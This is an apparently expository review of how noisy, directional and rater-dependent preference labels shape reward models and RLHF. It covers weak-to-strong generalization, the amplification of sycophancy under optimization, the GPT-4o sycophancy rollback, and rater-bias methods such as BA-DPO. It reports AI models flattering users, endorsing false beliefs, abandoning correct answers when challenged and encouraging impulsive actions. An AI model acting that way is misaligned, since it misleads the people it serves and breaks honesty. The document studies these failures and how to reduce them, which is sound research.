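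Better features also don't guarantee that a student will correct its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers tasks like distinguishing cows from camels, where most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The strong student separates the animal from the background better than the weak teacher. With enough teacher-labeled examples, the student always improves on the teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data. If their frequency differs, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. A preference dataset could have the same problem if an AI rater learned mostly from everyday questions and then labeled a set with many medical ones.

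### Supervisors that resemble the student

If students inherit the errors they can represent, a supervisor similar to the student should be a poor teacher. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by training all 12 pairings of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) and three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. They measured similarity as how much more often two models give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, than their accuracy alone would produce.

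Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

Students started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 percentage points from training on the supervisor's labels, compared with 11.2 from training on correct labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, so it avoided most of the supervisor's errors on these questions. It correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong.

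These results may arise because a similar supervisor passes on more of its errors, or because it has less new information to give the student. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first concerns flipped labels. Either way, similarity may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even between different developers. Errors in AI-generated preference labels may therefore become easier for the next model to reproduce.

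### Longer training and more trainable weights

Developers can change how closely a model fits its labels without changing its size. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using reward models that judge whether responses are harmless. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to label 4,000 pairs and trained three larger GPT-2 models on the labels, then did the same with the Pythia family. Models within each family share their pretraining data, so these comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of parameter count than Shen and colleagues' do.

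With more passes over the data, the students' accuracy fell toward that of the teacher that had labeled it. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended up below the teacher's 90.95%, which Yao and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity to fit the wrong labels. They also prove that a student's error can differ from its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, so a student trained until it fully agrees with its teacher is no more accurate than the teacher.

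Overfitting can begin before a model sees any pair twice. On ChatGPT's preference data, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass. This decline suggests that the student was learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors, since memorizing individual pairs would not help it fit new ones. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share of the performance gap by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

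Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that a simple network can follow a similar course. They prove that, with plentiful data, the student corrects its weak teacher's labels early in training, and they observe that training for too long can then reduce its accuracy. The findings about size and training time are therefore compatible, because larger students may copy fewer errors after a short run and still have the capacity to copy more of them in a long one.

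Limiting the number of trainable weights should hinder memorization more than it hinders learning a rule. Suppose a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final layer that combines 4,096 features into a score. That layer can fit arbitrary labels on up to 4,096 pairs if their feature differences are linearly independent, but generally not on 10,000, so random flips in the larger dataset would be hard to memorize. The layer could still learn a bias toward long responses, because that requires only one direction in the features that tracks length, and pretraining has probably supplied it.

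The experiments on science questions fit this reasoning, because in them a linear layer on frozen features was enough to copy a supervisor's errors. On several language tasks, Burns and colleagues found broadly similar results whether they trained only such a layer or the whole model. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights in each layer, but it brought no improvement at any size they tested.

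An image experiment in the same work shows how much the frozen features matter. AlexNet, an older network, labeled ImageNet photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The researchers used those labels to train final layers on two networks that had learned their features without any labels. The student with weaker features reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 63.7% when trained on correct labels. The student with stronger features reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9%. Better pretraining produced a more accurate student, but also a wider gap between training on AlexNet's labels and training on correct ones.

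### Does sycophancy grow with size?

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, is the best-studied behavior that directional flips could encourage. An early study by Perez and colleagues (2022), cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still describes sycophancy as tending to rise with model size.

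Newer measurements on factual questions suggest the opposite. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 questions, each with a single checkable answer. They asked each question with no user suggestion, with a correct one and with a wrong one. Larger models abandoned correct answers for wrong suggestions less often. When both the model's original answer and the user's suggestion were wrong, larger models were no better at finding the correct answer.

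All 14 models, whatever their size, were most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. Wording also had a large effect. Presenting a wrong answer as something "we think" cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%.

Two smaller analyses also found less sycophancy in larger models, with qualifications. *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which had small vision-language models score fantasy characters, reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size. The p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of only six models. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in the prompt change models' answers. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely, so model family and training method probably matter as well.

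The type of question may explain much of the conflict with the earlier finding. Seo and colleagues note that most previous work used opinion questions, where a model has no fact to weigh against the user's view. On factual questions, a larger model is more likely to know the answer, and this may outweigh any stronger tendency to agree. Newer models also had different post-training. Falling sycophancy on factual questions is therefore not evidence that larger models are worse at learning to agree with users from flipped labels.

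*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of models from five lineages to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Every model that had received only pretraining shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt. Dropping an answer after the user objected was largely absent in these models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so knowing more may do little to stop a model from giving way in a conversation. Pretraining alone can therefore make a model shift toward claims in the prompt, without any flipped preference labels, while giving way to objections is more plausibly learned from preference data.

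## What happens when labels favor the user's stated belief?

A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Muscle can't turn into fat, but a rater who favors agreement will prefer the response that says yes. If the user had guessed no, the same rater would prefer the response that says no. Flips toward sycophancy therefore depend on the belief stated in the prompt.

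These flips are directional, but agreement can't be seen in the response alone because it also depends on what the user said in the prompt. If half the users guess yes and half guess no, the labels favor neither answer overall, so counting how often each answer wins wouldn't reveal the flips. A reward model can still learn to favor agreement, because the labels favor it on both kinds of prompt.

### Do human labels favor agreement?

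The main early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the results to predict the raters' choices. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

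This tilt isn't a flip rate, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates the cases by having an AI grader judge whether the user's claim is correct and how much each response agrees with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

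| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. Only the Chatbot Arena voters show a strong preference for responses that agree with invalid moral claims. The two responses they compare usually come from different models, so they may also differ in quality.

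Correct labels can teach agreement too. Suppose users are right on 80% of prompts and raters never make a mistake. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to give agreement a bonus of 1.39 points, because the agreeing response wins 80% of the time. It will also apply that bonus when users are wrong.

Raters may also favor a false answer because it is convincing. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared corrections with highly persuasive responses that agreed with the misconception, each the best of 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Human raters usually preferred the explained corrections, but less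 reliably on harder topics. They didn't necessarily share the misconception and couldn't look anything up, so many of their errors may have occurred because they failed to spot a falsehood, rather than because they wanted to please.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the tilt toward the user's stated belief is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief themselves. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

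### From tilted labels to a reward gap

The theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* starts with a prompt that conveys a false belief and divides the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. It then considers mixed pairs, which contain one response of each kind. For each mixed pair, it takes the log-odds that the agreeing response wins, and averages them:

tilt = average of log(P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins))

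The average weights responses by how often the base policy, the model before preference training, produces them. Under the Bradley-Terry model these log-odds are score gaps, so if some set of scores reproduces all the recorded preferences, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model:

average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting = tilt

In the muscle question, one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters truly prefer the correction 60% of the time, but a third of their labels for it are flipped, then 20% of all labels are flipped and the agreeing response wins 60% of the recorded comparisons. The agreeing response therefore scores log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, higher than the correction.

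When 20% of the labels are flipped at random instead, the correction still leads agreement by 0.24 points, down from 0.41 with clean labels.

### How optimization amplifies the gap

With the usual penalty for drifting from the base policy, the ideal trained policy reweights the base policy's responses:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(k × reward)

k measures how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the base policy. Each unit of k multiplies the odds of agreeing with the user by 1.5 with directional flips and by 0.79 with random flips. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees with the user if the base policy agrees 20% of the time.

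| Labels | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 20% random flips | 16% | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% flips toward agreement | 27% | 36% | 66% | 94% |

When 60% of the labels favor agreeing with the user's stated belief, strong optimization produces a policy that agrees 94% of the time. With random flips, the policy still moves toward correcting the user, but more slowly.

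For any number of responses, the theory gives the change as a covariance:

change in P(agree) = Cov(A, e^(k × reward)) / average of e^(k × reward)

A is 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance and average are over the base policy's responses. Agreement therefore increases if the base policy's agreeing responses tend to have larger reward weights than its other responses. In the example with k = 2, the weights are 2.25 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. Their average is 1.25 and the covariance is 0.2, so agreement rises by 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16, from 20% to 36%.

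The covariance also depends on how often the base policy already agrees with the false belief, and optimization adds little agreement when the policy almost never does. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise this to about 0.2% at k = 2.

Best-of-N selection can amplify a tilt faster, because it uses only the ranking of responses. In the example with directional flips, it picks an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N samples agrees, which happens 59% of the time with 4 samples and 97% with 16. A 51–49 tilt in the labels would produce the same result. With random flips, the correction still ranks higher, so best-of-4 selection picks an agreeing response only when all four samples agree, which happens less than 0.2% of the time.

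### Why a majority of tilted pairs isn't enough

Labels can favor agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward gap against it. Suppose 90% of the base policy's agreeing responses are ordinary and beat the correction 60% of the time. The other 10% add dangerous advice and beat it only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

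The rare, decisive losses outweigh many narrow wins, so agreeing responses receive a slightly lower average reward.

This average predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. At k = 1, the policy in this example would drop most of the dangerous responses and give more of the ordinary agreeing ones, so agreement would rise from 20% to 25%. Conversely, if a few corrections score exceptionally well, agreement may rise under weak optimization and fall under strong optimization.

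The example also qualifies the claim that random flips create no gap. With 20% random flips, the ordinary agreeing responses win 56% of the time and the dangerous ones 21%. If raters compare these responses only with the correction, the average log-odds change from negative to +0.08. No single preference has reversed, but random flips shrink strong preferences most, so they can change the sign of an average over strong and weak ones.

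The link between tilt and reward is also weaker when no set of scores fits all the preferences. The paper proves that a positive tilt still guarantees a positive reward gap if the tilt is large enough relative to the reward model's error. For example, a tilt above 0.22 is enough if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. When the tilt is too small relative to the error, the reward gap can be negative, as in a constructed example with four responses where the tilt is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

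### Do real reward models favor agreement?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tests for the gap by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, or an objection to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

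Responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected the user on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected with "Are you sure?" Some of the difference in scores may come from style, because the instruction to agree could also make responses warmer or more assertive, and the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment.

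The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on those where it had favored correction. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. These results support the theory's account of optimization. They are weaker evidence about where the reward gap came from, because the researchers didn't measure the tilt in the reward models' training labels.

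Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects with the Claude 2 preference model. Best-of-N selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and tailor feedback to their tastes. The theory allows for both outcomes, since whether these behaviors increase or decrease depends on the prompts, the base policy and the reward.

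### A penalty for agreement

To stop optimization from increasing sycophancy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

The smallest penalty λ that prevents an increase in agreement is (1/k) × log(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses), or zero if this is negative. In the muscle example, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base policy. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, the penalized policy is closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

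The method needs a detector for whether the user's belief is false and whether the response endorses it. If the detector marks a true belief as false, the penalty discourages agreement with users who are right. If it misses implied agreement, a response that hints that the user is correct keeps its 0.41-point advantage, and training will favor such hints. The paper doesn't test the penalty in training.

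Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar correction. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They tested this on 300 poems that a user claimed to like or dislike. As best-of-N selection increased to 32 candidates, feedback chosen by the original reward came to depend more on the user's opinion, and feedback chosen by the corrected reward came to depend less on it. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test of the probe, because it can move the policy toward responses unlike any the probe was trained on. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle.

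### Sycophancy without tilted labels

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the labels don't favor agreement with mistaken users. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, abandoned a correct answer after a user challenged it. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%.

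By one measure, the labels usually favored agreement with the user only when the user's premise was true. When exactly one response in a training pair endorsed the premise, the labels favored that response 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

The increase came mainly from pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in when challenged 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo's rate to 35%. Reversing every label lowered it to 0.6%, even though the reversed labels favored the weaker model's responses. Blank and colleagues suggest that each of many pairs slightly reflects the difference between the two models. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the behavior.

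Other evidence indicates that much sycophancy arises before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example responses but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

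In their closest test to that of Blank and colleagues, the rate at which OLMo 3 gave way rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave way in most cases, so the two tests may capture different amounts of the same change. Many of the example responses also came from AI models that had undergone preference training, so earlier preference labels may have contributed indirectly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* likewise found that a related model, Tülu 3, gave way to objections most often after training on example responses, and that DPO then made it do so less.

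### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

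The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

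Changing the reward weights can have this effect even if no label changes. Suppose the main reward favors correcting the user by 0.5 points, and user ratings favor agreeing by 1 point. With 80% of the weight on the main reward and 20% on user ratings, the combined reward favors correcting by 0.2 points. With a 60/40 split, it favors agreeing by 0.1 points, so optimization pushes the policy toward agreeing. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights or the size of either effect.

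OpenAI shipped a noticeably sycophantic model after adding user approval to the reward, but this doesn't show that flipped preference labels were the cause. Thumbs-up ratings apply to single responses rather than pairs, and OpenAI changed several things at once without publishing an experiment that separated their effects. A thumbs-up that correctly records what a user liked also isn't a labeling error, unless the ratings are meant to measure accuracy or the user's longer-term interests.

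OpenAI's checks didn't stop the sycophantic model from being released. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. The trial partly measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting a bias in that approval.

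## What happens when errors depend on who did the labeling?

Flips toward a user's belief depend on the prompt, but flips can also depend on the rater. Suppose 100 raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short. The long answer wins half the time if they all click without reading, and also if 50 nearly always choose long answers and the other 50 nearly always choose short ones. If all 100 lean slightly toward long answers, the long answer might win 70% of the time.

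A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns nothing about length from careless or divided raters, but raters who share a lean teach it the 0.85-point length bonus worked out earlier. A record of who gave each label makes it easy to tell careless raters from divided ones, because each divided rater is consistent. The record helps much less with a shared lean, because the labels are the same as they would be if long answers really were better.

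### What adding raters can fix

Suppose the raters' biases toward long answers vary independently, with a typical size of 1 in log-odds. If the biases center on zero, their average will typically be about 0.1 away from zero with 100 raters and about 0.01 away with 10,000. If they center on 0.85, adding raters brings the average closer to 0.85, not to zero.

Many real pools probably fall between these cases, because raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may share errors that other groups don't have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey sampling:

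effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same group. With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. Hiring ten times as many people into the same five groups would raise this to only 50, while doubling the number of groups of 200 would raise it to 96. Nobody has directly measured this correlation for preference raters.

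### Raters who differ in care

Suppose half the raters judge carefully and the other half click at random. A response that careful raters prefer 88% of the time then wins 69% of the recorded comparisons, exactly as if someone had flipped 25% of careful raters' labels at random. Detecting a slight preference takes about four times as many comparisons as it would with careful raters alone. A developer who could identify the careless half and drop their labels would need to collect only twice as many. (This assumes that raters receive pairs at random. If the careless raters got every medical prompt, those prompts would have no useful labels.)

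Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each rater's reliability from the comparisons themselves, without test questions that have known answers. They add one number, c, to the Bradley-Terry model for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(c × (A's score − B's score))

A careful rater has a reliability c of 1, a random clicker has 0, and someone who consistently picks the worse response has −1. When two responses' scores differ by 2, these raters choose the better one 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. The algorithm estimates each rater's reliability from the current scores, re-estimates the scores with more weight on reliable raters, and repeats. Shejole and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods, with large gains when many raters were spammers.

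An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each rater a personal rate of random flips. The two models differ when one response is clearly better. A rater with a c of 0.5 picks the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 2 and 88% when it is 4, while a rater who flips 20% of labels at random picks it 73% and 79% of the time.

Both models need an assumption about the pool of raters as a whole. In the formula above, reversing the sign of every score and every c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a developer has to assume that most raters are trying to pick the better response. Liu and colleagues also point out that one person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some newer models address this limit by letting reliability vary with the type of prompt.

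These models also measure a rater's reliability largely by agreement with other raters. If nearly all raters favor long answers, the few who don't will contradict the learned scores and look careless. Giving them less weight then strengthens the shared bias.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids this reliance on the majority. In the PluriHarms harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

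Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The average harm rating rose because less consistent raters tended to give lower average harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a lean toward permissive judgments among those raters.

The rating scale could produce some of this pattern even if inconsistent raters share no bias. Random ratings from 0 to 100 average 50, so if careful raters place most prompts well above 50, careless raters will look permissive. In a choice between two responses, the same carelessness would only bring the labels closer to an even split. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close majorities. The result is good evidence that harm judgments depend on which raters a developer keeps, but weaker evidence that inconsistent raters share a bias. It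 is still unclear whether filtering them out improves a reward model.

Developers probably can't identify inconsistent raters by their background. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, and inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks. To find these raters, developers have to ask some questions twice, which makes labeling more expensive.

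### What one reward learns from opposed groups

Raters who disagree about values may each label perfectly by their own standards, but a single reward model has to rank the responses in one order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response.

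The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each response's total predicted wins equal its total recorded wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so of any two responses, the one with more recorded wins must have the higher score.

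Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical AI assistant for college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant can give three answers about paying for college. One covers only merit scholarships, one adds a brief mention of the grant, and one is mostly about the grant. High-income raters prefer them in that order. Low-income raters like the answer with the brief mention best and the scholarship-only answer least.

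| Answer | Borda count, 20% low-income raters | Borda count, 40% low-income raters |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships only | 80% | 60% |
| Brief mention of the grant | 60% | 70% |
| Mostly about the grant | 10% | 20% |

With a 20% minority, the reward model ranks the scholarship answer first. Once the minority exceeds one third, it ranks the brief mention first, even though most raters still prefer the scholarship answer. At 40%, the brief mention's best-fitting score is about 0.3 points higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority prefers.

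Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority vote. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The scholarship answer then ranks first whenever low-income raters are a minority, even a large one. Keeping only the majority vote therefore discards the information that would have favored the compromise, even though it looks like noise removal.

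Borda count also leaves out how much each answer matters to people. Suppose low-income students gain 20 points from the brief mention and everyone else loses 1. If those students are 20% of the population, the brief mention is better than the scholarship answer by 3.2 points on average, yet the reward model ranks it second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from these comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Borda count does give the right order if the differences between raters act like noise with the same distribution for every response, but opposed interests don't act that way. The researchers also caution that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the most extreme group dominate.

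Borda count can give raters a reason to flip labels on purpose. With a 40% minority, the high-income raters could claim to prefer the grant answer to the brief mention. This would lower the brief mention's count from 70% to 40%, and the high-income raters' favorite would come first with 60%.

A similar conflict arises when raters follow different instructions. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels. A model trained on both preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts, even though each set of labels was correct for its own goal.

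Training a separate reward model for each group would avoid the compromise, but the developer first has to find the groups. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were guessing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices aren't enough, in general, to identify the mix of rater types, which takes rankings of at least three responses.

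The gains from modeling groups of raters separately can be small. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 raters of Reddit summaries into two groups. Separate reward models for the two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three did little better than guessing, so this preliminary test can't show much about the value of grouping.

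### A bias that every rater shares

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, developed a version of DPO for biases that raters have in common. The developer first names an attribute that shouldn't affect the labels, such as length or the name in a signature. Each rater k then gets one bias parameter, θₖ:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(A's score − B's score + θₖ × (A's attribute − B's attribute))

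The attribute is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. When both responses have it or neither does, the bias term disappears and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The scores come from the policy, as in DPO, and the policy and the bias parameters are trained together.

The bias term changes how much the policy learns from each label. At the start of training, every label in ordinary DPO has a gradient weight of 0.5. If a rater's bias is 1, the weight is 0.27 for a choice that agrees with the bias and 0.73 for a choice that goes against it.

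The central theorem is that the labels can reveal how much these biases differ between raters, but not how large each one is. Suppose two raters compare the same response signed "Emily Miller" and "Greg Miller". One chooses Emily 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5) and the other 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). The name may add nothing to the response's quality, in which case the raters' biases are 1.5 and 0.5. Or the name may really be worth 1 point, in which case their biases are 0.5 and −0.5. Both explanations predict the same labels, and the raters' biases differ by 1 in both.

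Ferrara and colleagues prove that, for any number of raters, the labels determine every difference between raters' biases but not the average bias. In the proof, two raters who judge the same pair face the same score gap, so if the gap goes up by 1, both biases must go down by 1 to keep the predictions unchanged. The theorem requires that shared comparisons link all the raters, directly or through other raters, and that in those comparisons only one response has the attribute.

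Knowing who gave each label therefore doesn't show whether the earlier 70–30 record in favor of length reflects quality or bias, so the developer has to decide. By default, training starts with the original policy and all bias parameters at zero. In the experiments, the bias parameters then absorbed the raters' shared lean, and the policy mostly kept its original rate of the attribute, along with any bias it already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as signing with women's and men's names equally often, but length has no obvious target. A few labels from raters known to be unbiased could also settle the question, which Ferrara and colleagues leave for future work.

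Another result is that the policy can learn a bias that all the raters share, but not how each rater departs from the average. It receives the prompt but not the rater's identity, so it can't score the same response differently depending on who is judging. One bias parameter for the whole pool should therefore remove bias from the policy about as well as separate parameters for every rater.

### The test with planted names

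To test the method on a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. All three groups favored names typical of women, by about 1 log-odds point on average. The average bias toward names typical of Black Americans was similar, but one group slightly favored other names. The starting policies used each kind of name about half the time. The table shows the probability each trained policy gave to each kind of name.

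| Training method | Women's names, 0.5B model | Black-coded names, 0.5B model | Women's names, 8B model | Black-coded names, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for the pool | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus individual differences | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

(The models have 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.)

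DPO turned a moderate bias in the labels into near certainty in the policy. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the resulting shift, with no loss in quality according to a separate reward model. As predicted, tracking individual raters made almost no difference to the policy. However, the estimated rater biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted ones, so a developer could use the estimates to find biased raters.

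The method removed less of the racial bias in the smaller model, because pooling votes from groups with opposed biases understates the average bias. If half the raters have a bias of 3 and half a bias of −1, the average is 1. The first half choose the attribute 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so the pooled rate is 61%, which implies a bias of only 0.45. In the experiment, the average planted bias toward Black-coded names was 1.13, but the pooled votes implied 0.70 on pairs that differed only in the name. The single parameter settled slightly below 0.70, and the rest of the bias stayed in the policy.

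Methods designed to handle disagreement did little to reduce the shared bias. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups that the model fits worst, removed 4% to 18% of the shift. BA-DPO also depends on the developer naming every relevant attribute. When the researchers named only gender, BA-DPO removed 28% of the smaller model's gender shift and almost none of its racial shift.

The simulated raters behaved exactly as the method's formula assumes, which real raters may not do.

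### The test with real raters

The second test used 30,847 judgments from 227 people in MultiPref, excluding ties. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In pairs with a long response, that response won 73% of the judgments.

DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens and the larger model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed between 45% and 51% of the increase. Nobody knows how much it should have removed, since longer answers are sometimes better.

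The researchers therefore also checked how well the policy's implicit scores predicted the raters' choices on new pairs. After DPO, the predictions were more accurate for pairs whose responses differed greatly in length than for other pairs, by 13 percentage points in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. BA-DPO reduced these gaps to between 0 and 5 points. R-DPO, an existing method with a fixed length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the added length but made the gap negative, which suggests that it overcorrected. If large differences in length often accompany real differences in quality, choices on those pairs should be easier to predict, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that a policy is unbiased.

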